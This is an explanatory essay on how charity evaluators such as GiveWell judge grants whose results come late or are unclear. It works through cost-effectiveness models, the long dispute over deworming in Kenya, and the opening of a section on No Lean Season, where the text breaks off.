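# How charity evaluators judge recommendations when results are late or unclear, and what this suggests for AI advice

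## What charity evaluators do and why results come late or unclear

Charity evaluators research what charities achieve with donated money and recommend where donors should give. Grantmakers do much the same research but hand out the money themselves, usually for a small number of wealthy donors. Both have to direct funds before anyone can see what the funds achieve, and often the effect never becomes clear. A mosquito net that a family hangs in 2027 may prevent a death in 2028, but no one will be able to identify the child who would have died. Anyone judging the advice therefore has to rely, often for years, on something other than the result.

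GiveWell, a US non-profit that works mostly on global health, is the best-known charity evaluator. It publishes its recommendations with the models and reasoning behind them, so that any donor can use them. In its review of the year's grantmaking, GiveWell (2026) reports approving $418 million between February 2025 and January 2026, in 131 grants to 69 organisations. About $109 million went to its Top Charities, a short list of programmes that deliver things like nets and vitamin A, and the other $309 million went to a wider range of work. In its annual metrics, which use a slightly different count of $427 million, GiveWell (2026) estimates that the programmes will save 86,000 lives. Staff calculated that figure from models rather than by counting survivors.

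The sums are growing fast. By July 2026, GiveWell had already committed over $400 million for the year and thought the total might approach or exceed $1 billion (*Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Much of the new money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker and adviser to donors that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its largest funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. At the end of November, Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) announced a further increase, which brings the total for 2026 through 2028 to $4.5 billion.

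Coefficient Giving's own grants range much more widely. It puts its total since 2014 at over $8 billion, across more than 6,000 grants and 14 funds, and picks causes by how important and neglected they are and how much progress extra money could bring. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the 2025 total as over $1 billion and lists among past successes a malaria vaccine trial, campaigns to build more housing, farm animal welfare and AI safety. Some of this work is much harder to follow up than a net distribution, where someone can count the nets. For example, it is less clear how to measure one housing campaign's contribution to a law that several groups wanted.

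### A small cost-effectiveness model

The main quantitative tool for global health grants at both organisations is cost-effectiveness analysis, a model that combines cost, reach, effect size and other inputs to estimate the good done per dollar. In an invented example, a charity asks for $1 million to protect young children against a disease. At $20 a child, the money covers 50,000 children. Without the programme, 1% of them, or 500, would die within the year. The programme cuts deaths by 10%, so it averts 50 deaths at $20,000 each.

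Now suppose that only a third of the children really get the treatment, while the charity spends the full $1 million.

| | As planned | A third reached |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Children who get the treatment | 50,000 | about 16,700 |
| Deaths among them without the programme | 500 | about 167 |
| Deaths averted (10%) | 50 | about 17 |
| Cost per death averted | $20,000 | $60,000 |

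The treatment is equally effective in both columns, but the cost of averting a death triples. The calculation multiplies its inputs, so an error in any one of them changes the result by the same factor.

The inputs also come from different kinds of evidence. Evaluators usually estimate reach from monitoring data, which are routine figures, often collected by the charity itself, on whether a programme got to people as intended. The best source for the effect size is a randomised trial, which assigns people or places to a programme by chance so that researchers can credit later differences to the programme. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, since even an excellent trial in one country doesn't measure how many children in another country swallowed the capsule.

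Real programmes can be far cheaper than the invented one. On its podcast, GiveWell puts the cost of vitamin A supplementation at $1 to $2 per child per year, and says 11 large randomised trials together suggest that it cuts child deaths by about 20%. GiveWell's estimated cost per life saved still ranges from $1,000 to $8,500 depending on the location. A gap like that can arise even if the capsules are identical, since halving the death rate in the toy model doubles the cost of averting a death.

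GiveWell publishes ranges for some of its inputs, which show how much uncertainty each one adds to a model's result. *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* models a charity that gives cash to poor households. The share of spending that reaches people as cash is fairly certain, and varying it across its plausible range moves the result only between 3.0 and 3.4 times GiveWell's benchmark. Two other inputs each move the result between 2.6 and 4.0 times the benchmark. One is how much of the gain lasts beyond the first year, and the other is the value GiveWell places on doubling a person's consumption for a year, which is a moral judgement that no survey of recipients' spending could settle.

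GiveWell (2026) describes its cost-effectiveness analyses as the most important single input into its recommendations, but calls the numbers "extremely rough" and warns readers against taking them literally. It says it also relies heavily on factors such as an organisation's track record when two estimates are close.

### The benchmark multiple and the funding bar

An evaluator needs a common unit to compare a programme that saves lives with one that raises incomes. GiveWell assigns one unit of value to doubling one person's consumption for a year and weights other benefits relative to that. It then compares each programme with a fixed benchmark of about 0.003 units per dollar, or one unit for roughly $330. A multiple of 10x means ten times as much good per dollar as the benchmark.

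Suppose, continuing with invented numbers, that averting a child's death is worth 120 units. The toy programme then produces 6,000 units for $1 million, or 0.006 per dollar, which is 2x. If it reaches only a third of the children, the figure falls to about 0.7x, and giving people cash would do more good. A reader who values averting a child's death at 60 units would get 1x for the original programme from the same facts.

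Whether 2x is good enough depends on the funding bar, the multiple that a grant must normally reach. GiveWell generally used a bar of 8x during 2025, when its average grant was about 16x, and had lowered it to 6x by May 2026. If averting a death is weighted at 120 units, a programme must avert a death for less than about $6,700 to clear the 6x bar. GiveWell lowered the bar because it expected to have more money, which would let it fund less cost-effective programmes. It estimated that the change might add around $90 million in grants in 2026.

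Changes in the funding bar make past decisions harder to judge. A programme that GiveWell rated at 7x would normally have missed out in 2025 and qualified in the summer of 2026, though nobody had learned anything new about it. Coefficient Giving's bar also changes, and it uses different units. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving lowers its bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to 1,000x, where 1,000x means, for example, saving a year of healthy life for $100. It converts 1,000x to roughly 4.5x on GiveWell's scale.

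GiveWell used to express cost-effectiveness in multiples of a benchmark it called "cash", meaning the flagship programme of GiveDirectly, the cash charity mentioned above. In November 2024 it announced a re-evaluation of that programme, with a new estimate three to four times the old one (GiveWell, 2024). It gave four reasons for the increase, the largest being gains to people who had not received any money.

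GiveDirectly has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but its explanation of what changed quotes GiveWell's workings at length. Egger and colleagues had studied Kenyan households that received transfers in 2015 and estimated that each $1,000 generated $2,500 of local economic activity. GiveWell had previously assumed that neighbours ended up slightly worse off. It now accepted that they gained, but counted only 60% of the measured spillover because of doubts about the study, and then 80% of that in Kenya because the programme might work differently elsewhere in the country or at larger scale, leaving 48%. GiveWell called the adjustment "highly subjective". The study had been public as a working paper since 2019, so GiveWell was responsible for part of the five-year wait.

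In November 2025, GiveWell changed the definition of its unit but kept its size. If it had raised the unit to match the new estimate, every other programme's multiple would have fallen to a third or a quarter of its old value. A 10x programme would have become about 3x with no change in what it did. The benchmark is now the value of doubling consumption for someone living on $2.15 a day (in 2017 dollars, adjusted for local prices), excluding any effects on health, deaths or the wider economy. GiveWell says it chose this method partly because the result was close to the old value. Old and new multiples therefore remain comparable, and GiveDirectly's programme, which used to define the unit, is now rated at 3x to 4x.

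### Four reasons why results may not settle the question

A funder who pays for the toy programme and waits may still not learn whether the recommendation was right, for four quite different reasons.

Some results come too late to guide the next grant. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* describes a grant for a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. Staff assumed that the final confirmatory trial would finish eight years after the grant. They estimated that 3.3 million patients might then take the drug and that it might cut their risk of dying by 0.6 percentage points, preventing about 19,900 deaths a year. They valued a year of that benefit at $54 billion in their own units, multiplied by a 40% chance that the trials would succeed, and divided by $7 million in total costs to get about 3,000x.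 A programme officer who waited for the outcome before making another such grant would wait most of a decade. Deworming is the extreme case, with researchers still following the children's incomes twenty years later.

Results can also arrive on time but be too noisy to interpret. Suppose the toy programme has a comparison group of another 50,000 children who get nothing. If the model is exactly right, 500 of those children die, compared with 450 of the treated ones. But deaths vary by chance, and the difference between two groups of this size has a standard deviation of about 31. The true effect is only 1.6 times that, so a programme that works just as promised could easily show no clear benefit. If the charity reached only a third of the children, the expected difference would fall to 17 deaths, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the full effect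 at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need nearly 150,000 children in each group, about three times as many as the grant pays for. Evaluators therefore often use a proxy outcome, which they can measure now in place of the result that matters. For chlorine dispensers, the proxy is chlorine in drinking water, and the estimate depends on how accurate those readings are.

Evaluators also have to estimate what would have happened without a grant, known as the counterfactual. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a $276 million grant for 92 million mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 through 2029. GiveWell thinks that 46 million of those nets would not otherwise reach anyone, and that they will avert roughly 67,000 deaths. Before deciding, it checked its assumptions about earlier campaigns against a national survey, which showed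 a fall in malaria infections close to its prediction. It also paid a local firm to interview households, who confirmed the records of nets received. These are good checks on whether nets arrive and work, but they provide little evidence for the 46 million figure. That figure depends on what other funders and the government would have done without the grant, which GiveWell cannot observe once it has made the grant. A randomised trial's control group helps measure the effect of the programme, but not the effect of the funder's decision to pay for it. The counterfactual is even harder to estimate for technical assistance, where the grant pays for expertise that helps a government run a programme it might have run anyway.

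Finally, people can agree on what a programme achieved and still disagree about how much it was worth. The toy programme fell from 2x to 1x when the weight on a child's death was halved. GiveDirectly argues that counting only consumption and health may undervalue what cash does for people's lives, including their psychological wellbeing. More data on consumption would not resolve this objection. The dispute about StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression, was largely about how to put wellbeing on the same scale as other benefits.

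### Good decisions and good outcomes

Even a prompt, clear and undisputed result is weaker evidence about the advice than it looks. Suppose a funder can choose between the toy programme, which will almost certainly avert 50 deaths, and a riskier one that has a 30% chance of averting 300 and otherwise achieves nothing. The riskier programme averts 90 deaths on average, so it is the better choice if the probabilities are right and the aim is to avert as many deaths as possible. A funder who chooses it for that reason still has a 70% chance of complete failure, while one who chooses it because the brochure had a nice photograph might succeed. Anyone judging the two funders by those results alone would wrongly conclude that the second had made the wiser decision.

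Real cases are rarely so simple, but luck affects them too. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a discussion of its reviews of past grants, describes a programme that turned out to be about twice as cost-effective as predicted, partly because donors' dollars now bought more local wages and cash transfers. Alex Cohen of GiveWell concluded that estimates made at the time of a grant are "pretty noisy". GiveWell counts underestimates as errors too, since they may lead a funder to give a programme too little. That seems right, even though donors in this case got more for their money than expected.

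Success stories are even harder to learn from when someone has picked them out afterwards. The CEO's letter describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a students' side project to train AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year. The letter says that many of the best grantees did not look promising at the start. To tell whether the funder had good judgement or just made enough grants for some to succeed by luck, a reader would also need to know about the grants that looked equally unpromising and came to nothing.

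Coefficient Giving is publicly making a large bet of this kind. *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains that the organization is spending faster because it expects other donors to bring much more money later. Whether they do depends on very volatile assets and on how much of them their owners give away. Coefficient Giving prefers to decide using the information it has now and correct course as it goes. If the money never comes, the decision will look bad, but it might still have been reasonable. Judging that would require asking what the staff knew in September 2026 and whether they weighed it sensibly.

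This is why evaluators also examine how someone reached a recommendation, including which inputs matter most to the conclusion, where they came from, and how likely success seemed beforehand. A little over a year after the tuberculosis grant, and without waiting for the final results, Open Philanthropy's staff reviewed their model and decided that they should have put the chance of success nearer 30% than 40%. They also now thought that their money had brought the drug forward by about three years instead of one, and that widespread use might take 18 years instead of eight. The first two changes together multiply the estimated return by 2.25. Ten more years of the 2% annual decline in cases that the model assumes would reduce that by a little under a fifth. The grant therefore looked better than before, and anyone who disagrees can see which estimates to dispute. The most important is probably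 the three years, because the improvement depends on it and even a successful trial will not show when the drug would have arrived without the grant.

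## Deworming and a twenty-year trial

Parasitic worms infect a large share of children in many poor countries. Majid, Kang and Hotez (2019), in *Resolving "worm wars"*, cite estimates that almost 1 billion people have worms that spread through soil and 140 million have schistosomiasis, which spreads through fresh water. Most infections are light and often cause no symptoms. Treating a child costs around $1, less than testing one, so mass deworming programmes give pills to every child in a school or community, infected or not.

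GiveWell supports deworming mainly because it thinks there is a small chance that children who take the pills will earn much more as adults, rather than for the health benefits. Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues at SoGive, which also analyses charities, report that GiveWell moved around $40 million to deworming in the year to June 2022. Nearly all the direct evidence on adult incomes comes from one trial in western Kenya, and its results are still very open to dispute after more than twenty years.

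### The trial and its follow-ups

In 1998 a non-profit began a programme to deworm pupils at 75 primary schools in Busia, a farming district where over 90% of children had worms. To decide which schools went first, the organisers listed them by area and enrolment and put every third one in the same group (Walker, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming*). One group of 25 schools started in 1998, another in 1999 and the last in 2001. Researchers generally treat the study as a randomised trial. The assignment was not strictly random, but the groups looked similar at the start on a wide range of characteristics.

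The follow-ups compare pupils from the first two groups with pupils from the third. Since the third group also got the pills eventually, the comparison measures the effect of about 2.4 extra years of deworming rather than the effect of deworming versus none.

Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer, the economists who published the first results in 2004, found that deworming reduced absence from school but found no evidence that it improved test scores. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials of social programmes, untreated pupils in the treatment schools also had fewer worms and attended more, as did children living within three kilometres of those schools. A child without worms passes fewer eggs into the soil, which would help explain these benefits. They are also a good reason to assign whole schools, because if the organisers had treated half of each class, researchers comparing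 the two halves would have missed the benefit to the untreated half.

Researchers then followed a sample of about 7,500 pupils into adulthood and interviewed them roughly 10, 15 and 20 years after the programme began. In the last survey they reached 84% of those still alive, most of whom were between 29 and 35.

Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, in *Twenty Year Economic Impacts of Deworming*, report the following differences between the treatment and control groups, in 2017 dollars adjusted for local prices:

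| | Gain per year | Standard error | Gain relative to control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person, all surveys | $305 | $159 | 14% |
| Individual earnings, all surveys | $80 | $76 | 7% |
| Consumption per person, 20-year survey | $199 | $130 | 10% |
| Individual earnings, 20-year survey | $85 | $171 | 4% |

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error. None of these estimates meets that threshold, although the first comes close. They are imprecise partly because the organisers assigned whole schools rather than individual pupils, so the study has only 75 independent units, however many pupils the researchers interview.

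The results also differ oddly by age. In the 20-year survey, people who were over 12 when the programme began consumed $575 a year more than their control group (standard error $199), while those who were 12 or younger consumed $96 less (standard error $132). The older control pupils had received less than a year of free deworming on average by the time they left school, compared with 2.4 years for the younger ones, so perhaps the first year or two of treatment matters most. That could explain why the younger group gained less, but not why it consumed less than its control group, which is probably noise.

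### The worm wars

The trial became the centre of a long and sometimes bad-tempered dispute known as the worm wars. In 2015 two teams of epidemiologists published reanalyses of the original data. Alexander Aiken and colleagues corrected errors in the first paper, which removed the gains it had reported for schools three to six kilometres away but not the better attendance in the treatment schools. Calum Davey and colleagues applied methods more common in medical trials and found some evidence of better attendance, but thought the risk of bias was high. Hicks, Kremer and Miguel replied in *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* (2015) that the wider evidence still showed mass deworming to be a cost-effective investment.

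The other half of the dispute was about trials elsewhere. There have been dozens, nearly all short, and reviewers who combined their results found little benefit. In 2015 Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence, reviewed 45 trials and concluded that mass treatment does not improve average nutrition, haemoglobin, cognition, school performance or survival. Reviewers for the Campbell Collaboration, which does similar work on social programmes, were almost as pessimistic in 2016. A third team, led by Kevin Croke and including Miguel and Kremer, looked only at weight and found that treatment increased it.

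David Roodman, then an adviser to GiveWell, compared the three in GiveWell's *How thin the reed?* and found that they hardly disagreed:

| Review | Average weight gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane, 2015 | 0.08 kg | −0.11 to 0.27 |
| Campbell, 2016 | 0.09 kg | −0.09 to 0.28 |
| Croke and colleagues, 2016 | 0.13 kg | 0.03 to 0.24 |

All three results are compatible with a gain of about 0.1 kg. Croke and colleagues used more data, so their interval was narrower, and it happened to exclude zero. Cochrane's reviewers treated a lack of strong evidence for an effect as strong evidence against one. When they updated their review in 2019, their estimate rose to 0.11 kg.

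A tenth of a kilogram may still be too little to matter. Roodman answered that an average over all children hides the effect on the sick ones. In trials that treated only children with known infections, the Cochrane reviewers found a gain of 0.75 kg. If a small minority gain that much and everyone else gains nothing, the average will be tiny, and most trials will be too small to detect it. He was less comfortable about the other outcomes, such as haemoglobin and cognition, where the estimates were closer to zero. Defenders of mass treatment also point to its price. *Should the WHO withdraw support for mass deworming?* estimates that it produces more than 35 times as much weight gain per dollar as school feeding programmes.

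Roodman also found some support for the Kenyan result in the trial's data. Schools on low ground were closer to Lake Victoria, where the snails that carry schistosomiasis live, and so probably had heavier infections. The increase in adult wages was concentrated at those schools, as one would expect if deworming were the cause. This is encouraging, although he was searching data that others had already analysed many times.

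It also suggests that the benefit will be smaller in places with fewer worms. When Roodman wrote, the typical GiveWell staff member multiplied the Kenyan effect by 14% to allow for this, and Roodman thought even 14% might be too high for one of the charities. GiveWell also applies a separate discount for doubts about the trial itself.

### From 10.9% to 1.4%

GiveWell averaged the earnings and consumption results across the surveys and got an effect of 0.109 on the natural logarithm of income. For small changes, a difference in logs is close to a percentage change, so GiveWell and its critics usually call this a 10.9% increase, though the exact figure is 11.5%.

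GiveWell thinks the true effect on income is much smaller than the trial measured. Before looking at the long-run results, its staff estimated that deworming might raise incomes by about 1%, through things like nutrition and schooling. This was their prior, the effect they would have expected without the long-run surveys. They then combined it with the trial's result and settled on 1.4%, which is 13% of the measured effect. The 13% is GiveWell's replicability adjustment for deworming, its estimate of how much of the measured effect would remain if someone could run a perfect version of the same trial in the same place.

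The standard way to combine a prior with a new result is a precision-weighted average. Precision is one divided by the square of the standard error, so a noisy estimate gets little weight. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the formula is:

combined estimate = (1 − *w*) × prior + *w* × trial result

*w* = (prior's standard deviation)² ÷ [(prior's standard deviation)² + (trial's standard error)²]

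With a prior of 1% and a trial result of 10.9%, a combined estimate of 1.4% requires *w* = (1.4 − 1) ÷ (10.9 − 1), which is about 0.04. GiveWell in effect puts 4% of the weight on the trial and 96% on its prior. The 13% would be the weight on the trial only if the prior were zero. Of the final 1.4 percentage points, about 0.96 come from the prior and 0.44 from the trial.

We can work backwards from this to how confident the prior must be. SoGive's *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022) uses a standard error of 6.61 percentage points for the trial's combined result. For the trial to get 4% of the weight, the prior needs a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so that almost all plausible effects lie below 4%. If GiveWell were less sure and used 3 points instead, the trial would get 17% of the weight and the estimate would rise to 2.7%, nearly doubling the estimated value of deworming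 without new data.

GiveWell's method is partly informal, and its staff never chose a weight of 4%. They made one estimate from specific mechanisms, another from a series of subjective judgements about how well studies like this hold up, and a third from a qualitative reading of all the evidence. The precision-weighted average therefore shows what GiveWell's numbers imply but doesn't describe how staff produced them. SoGive, which rebuilt the calculation, thinks the published version of the mechanism estimate contains an error and that its adjustment should be 12.7% rather than 15%.

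GiveWell can apply a discount this large without rejecting the trial, because a sound trial of this size could easily produce an estimate of 10.9% if the true effect were 1.4%. The gap is less than one and a half standard errors. The bigger problem is that the trial was far too small to reliably detect the effect GiveWell now expects. For an 80% chance of detecting 1.4% at the usual significance level, the standard error would have to fall to about 0.5 points. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of schools, that would take about 175 times as many schools, or about 13,000. A second trial of the same size with the same result would raise the combined estimate only to about 1.8%.

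### Predicting late results from early ones

To avoid such long waits, economists have looked for ways to estimate late effects from early measurements. The best-known method is the surrogate index, which Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed in a 2019 paper of that name. It needs two datasets. The first comes from a trial that has early measurements, called surrogates, but no late outcomes yet. The second includes both the surrogates and the late outcome for each person, and these people need not have taken part in a trial.

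Researchers first use the second group to learn how the surrogates predict the late outcome, for example how much more people earn at 35 if they stayed in school longer and were heavier as children. They then use that relationship to predict the income of each person in the trial. The difference between the average predictions for the treatment and control groups is the estimated long-run effect. Athey and her co-authors tested this on a job training programme in California. Using employment data from the first year and a half, they closely predicted the programme's average effect on employment over nine years.

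For this to work, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the surrogates. Suppose deworming makes children less tired, so they make more friends, who later help them find jobs. If no early survey asked about friends, the index will miss that part of the effect. The relationship between the surrogates and the outcome must also be the same in both groups. A year of extra schooling might be worth more to a Kenyan who left school in 2003 than to people in another study.

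SoGive tried to rebuild GiveWell's prior with a method much like a crude surrogate index, using one measure at a time. The method multiplies the early effect on a measure by an estimate of how that measure relates to earnings. For weight and IQ, it then scales the result up to 2.41 years of treatment.

| Measure | Effect of deworming | Assumed effect on earnings | Predicted gain in earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
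| Weight | 0.11 standard deviations | 3% per standard deviation | 0.64% |
| Schooling | 0.15 years | 8.3% per year | 1.25% |
| IQ | 0.2 points | 0.7% per point | 0.23% |

Even if these effects are completely separate, they add up to only 2.1%, about a fifth of what researchers measured in the long-run surveys. The schooling figure comes from the 10-year follow-up of the same trial, so it isn't really an early one either, and its confidence interval includes zero.

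So either deworming helps in some way that the early measures missed, or the late result is mostly luck. There is some evidence for the first explanation. SoGive cites a study by Owen Ozier, who found that children born in the treated communities during the programme did better on cognitive tests ten years later. The effect was about twice as large for those with older siblings at school at the time, presumably because they caught fewer worms from those siblings. But nobody can tell from the income surveys alone which explanation is right. GiveWell's prior already reflects the early measures, so by giving the trial 4% of the weight, GiveWell is in effect judging that those measures are probably about right.

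### Whether the gains fade

GiveWell counted the income gain for 40 years, starting eight years after treatment, and until 2023 it assumed that the percentage gain stayed constant. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that looks for cost-effective ways to increase happiness, tried to replicate GiveWell's model and noticed that the percentage gain was not constant in the survey results.

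| | About 10 years | About 15 years | About 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group's annual earnings | $330 | $1,165 | $2,133 |
| Gain in earnings | $87 | $83 | $85 |
| Control group's annual consumption | not collected | $2,878 | $2,044 |
| Gain in consumption | not collected | $1,011 | $199 |
| Combined effect in logs | 0.234 | 0.185 | 0.066 |

A fall from 0.234 to 0.066 in ten years is a decline of about 12% a year. If the effect keeps shrinking at that rate for the rest of people's working lives, the total benefit is 60% smaller. The institute calculated that this would put nearly all of GiveWell's recommended deworming charities below the 10x bar GiveWell was using at the time.

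According to the institute, GiveWell said it knew about the decline and gave two reasons for ignoring it. First, it had a strong prior that the effect was constant, because better education should help people throughout their careers, and it thought the surveys were too noisy to overturn that prior. Second, it had already cut the measured effect by 87%, which it considered more than enough to cover problems of this kind.

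The institute wasn't convinced by either. Effects had faded in its earlier work on cash transfers and psychotherapy, so it saw no reason to start from the opposite assumption. It also objected to the idea that a large general discount could absorb any specific error found later. If an analyst corrects one input and then adjusts another to get back to the answer that seemed plausible, it isn't clear what the model is for. I think any evaluator with a large subjective discount in its spreadsheet would be strongly tempted to do this, and outsiders can only check for it if the evaluator writes down what the discount covers.

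GiveWell changed its model, and Cohen, the GiveWell researcher who wrote up the change, credited the institute's criticism. He gave a 50% chance that the surveys show a real decline and a 50% chance that they are noisy measurements of one constant effect. He then applied the scepticism about the trial to each survey separately, using the same 1% prior, and got gains of about 1.6%, 1.5% and 1.3%. Extending that trend to 40 years gives a total benefit of 0.093 in GiveWell's units, 19% lower than the 0.115 for a constant effect. Because the decline gets half the weight, the estimated benefit falls by about 10%.

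The two sides started from the same surveys and reached 60% and 10%. Most of the difference comes from the prior. The institute applied the full decline and kept the 13% adjustment. Cohen first shrank each survey's estimate towards 1%, which flattens a steep decline because the estimates all end up close together. If 1% is the right prior, his approach is more consistent, but it also means that almost no pattern in these surveys could have changed the answer much.

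The starting assumption that the effect stays constant over time has weaker support. Cohen looked quickly at ten long-run studies of other childhood programmes and conditions. Three suggested that effects on income decline, two suggested that they increase, and five were mixed. He had first counted three as increasing and corrected this after publication. He says he has low confidence in this review and that starting from an assumption of decline would have led to a larger cut.

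The table also shows that the earnings gain in dollars hardly changed, from $87 a year at the first survey to $85 at the last. The percentage gain fell because the control group's earnings rose more than sixfold. GiveWell is right to treat this as a decline, since its unit of value is a doubling of consumption. But part of the rise in earnings may come from changes in the surveys. A quarter of the sample was still in school at the first survey, and the researchers only began counting farm profits at the second. The consumption figures are no easier to interpret, because the very large gain at 15 years comes from a small subsample.

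### Whether other workers lose

SoGive spent about 200 hours on its own review and raised a different problem. Suppose deworming makes someone slightly healthier, just enough to get a factory job that would otherwise have gone to a neighbour, who stays on the farm. A survey will show a large gain for the person who got the job, even though the community is hardly richer. If the neighbour is in the control group, the measured gap between the groups will be larger still.

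Lewit-Mendes and colleagues call the neighbours "economic losers". They thought these neighbours' losses might explain why the late effects were so much larger than the early ones, and GiveWell had allowed only 3% for them. To estimate the losses, they assumed that gains in self-employment are real while gains in wages come at someone else's expense. Across the surveys, self-employment profits rose by $41 and wages by $81, so they kept only 41/122 of the measured effect, which cut it from 10.9% to 3.66%.

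That is a rough assumption and could be wrong in either direction. A self-employed trader can take customers from other traders, and an employer may pay a worker more because the worker produces more. SoGive says others could reasonably disagree with the details, which rest partly on its authors' intuitions and the time some of them had spent in that part of Kenya.

Readers of SoGive's post objected to the idea itself. One pointed out that people who took the pills might have moved away for work or started businesses without displacing anyone, and that their extra spending might have created jobs for others. Another thought SoGive was treating the number of good jobs as fixed. SoGive replied that it would have made a much bigger cut if it had thought competition for jobs was the most likely explanation. It thought only that the harm to other workers probably outweighed any benefit to them,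 and by more than GiveWell's 3%. The first critic then read the longer documents and withdrew a complaint that the adjustment was arbitrary. A third reader mentioned a study of an education expansion in India in which effects on other workers had greatly reduced the overall benefit. That study makes the mechanism more believable but doesn't show that it happened in Busia.

With some smaller changes, SoGive's replicability adjustment came to 7.2%, compared with GiveWell's 13%. Its expected income gain was 0.8% instead of 1.4%, and it rated the deworming charities at 6x to 10x cash transfers instead of 12x to 19x. These differences are large for a donor, but the rating fell by only about half, even though SoGive had cut the trial result by two thirds and made other changes. The trial has little weight in the estimate, so changing its result has a limited effect. In one version, SoGive ignored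 the long-run surveys and relied on weight gain alone, which put the cost of doubling someone's consumption for a year at £42 to £74, depending on the charity. Adding the surveys back, with the cut for economic losers, lowered it to £39 to £67.

### Off the list, then a gradual exit

In August 2022 GiveWell removed its four deworming programmes from its list of top charities. Green (2022), in *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, asked whether the "worm wars" were back. GiveWell explained in *Changes to our top charity criteria and a new giving option* that its view of deworming had not changed, but that a top charity now had to offer a high likelihood of substantial impact as well as good value on average. It expected to keep funding deworming through a separate fund for riskier grants. Evidence Action, which runs one of the four programmes, quoted GiveWell as saying it still thought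 deworming was cost-effective.

This distinction is reasonable because the 1.4% could describe two different situations. Deworming could reliably raise incomes by 1.4% in a place like Busia, or it could have a 13% chance of raising them by 10.9% and an 87% chance of doing nothing. Both have the same average, so a cost-effectiveness analysis rates them the same. GiveWell's phrase about "a small chance" of large gains is closer to the second, which a donor who wants to be fairly sure of helping someone would not choose. GiveWell needed a clearer idea of the list's purpose to make that decision, but it did not need a new study.

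Three years later GiveWell went further and planned to reduce its support for deworming over time (GiveWell, 2025). Alongside this plan, it made a $1.4 million grant to Evidence Action's Deworm the World programme. The grant includes a final year of funding, for 2027, in Kenya and in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, Pakistan. It also continues support in four Nigerian states, where GiveWell thinks children still have a moderate risk of infection.

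The main reason for leaving Kenya is that worm infections have become much less common. Surveys found soil-transmitted worms in 32% of children tested there in 2012 and about 6% in 2021–22. GiveWell had assumed in its model that, without its money, infection would return to its pre-programme level. It now thinks this overstates the value of continuing. Deworming grants had also taken up a lot of staff time for fairly little spending. In Pakistan, the programme only just reached 10x even if GiveWell assumed that infections had not fallen at all.

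When GiveWell decided to leave a country, it relied largely on infection surveys, which take a year or two, and hardly at all on the income surveys that people had argued about for a decade. Infection surveys can show whether worms are still common enough to make it worth finding out if deworming raises incomes, though they can't measure the effect on income itself.

GiveWell's main worry is that infections will rise again if the Kenyan government stops treatment, and it admits that it has collected little information on what happens to deworming programmes after its funding ends. If Deworm the World leaves in 2027 and no other partner takes over, GiveWell estimates a 65% chance that the government will pay for some deworming activity in 2028 and a 55% chance that it will in 2029. Within a few years, it will at least be clear whether the government paid.

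### The participants' children and the fifth survey

Meanwhile, Walker and colleagues asked the original pupils about their own children and found a possible benefit that GiveWell's income model hadn't included. In the 2023 version of the paper, 76 of every 1,000 children born to people in the control group died before the age of five, compared with 59 in the treatment group, which is 22% lower. The researchers think several things may have contributed, including better health and education among mothers, higher living standards among fathers, and more use of medical care.

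The supplement to a newer version, *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming* (Walker, Asman and colleagues, 2026), puts the reduction at 17 deaths per 1,000 births, with a standard error of 7, based on just over 10,000 births. The estimate stays between 15 and 17 when the sample is weighted differently. This result is statistically stronger than the income results, and the authors specified the main analysis in advance. If it is right, it could matter a great deal, because GiveWell puts a high value on preventing a child's death.

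The range of plausible effects on child mortality is still wide, from about 3 to 31 fewer deaths per 1,000. The families also come from the same 75 schools as before, so the mortality result isn't an independent repeat of the trial. If the treatment schools happened to serve slightly better-off communities in ways nobody measured, both incomes and child survival would look better. A reduction in deaths this large, years after a parent took deworming pills, needs the same scepticism as a 10.9% rise in income. The Unjournal, which pays for public reviews of research, has commissioned two evaluations of the paper.

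Cohen also expected to use a fifth round of surveys to update GiveWell's estimate of how the gains change over time. By September 2025 the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans before analysing a trial, had a plan for part of this round but no results. The new data will be useful, but probably won't settle the argument about whether the gains fade. If the effect has stayed at 0.109, the survey should find a gain of about 11%. If it has kept falling by 12% a year from 0.066, the survey should find about 3.5% after another five years. These differ by about seven percentage points, and the standard error on consumption in the 20-year survey was more than six. After GiveWell's discount, the two views predict gains of about 1.4% and 1.2%, a difference too small for any survey of this size to detect.

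## No Lean Season and the trial at scale

Researchers still disagree after twenty years about whether deworming raised anyone's income. No Lean Season, which lent farm workers in Bangladesh bus fare, also aimed to raise incomes. But Evidence Action knew within about a year of expanding the programme that it wasn't working as planned.

In Rangpur, in northern Bangladesh, there is little farm work between planting the main rice crop and harvesting it in November and December. Wages are low, food is expensive, and more than half of landless households skip meals or eat smaller ones. About a third of poor households send someone, nearly always a man, to work elsewhere for a few months. Others would do the same if they could pay for the journey. No Lean Season offered an interest-free loan of about $18 to households that said they would send an adult. Evidence Action, which also runs Deworm the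 World, designed and oversaw the programme, and a local microfinance organisation made the loans.

### The early trials and GiveWell's estimate

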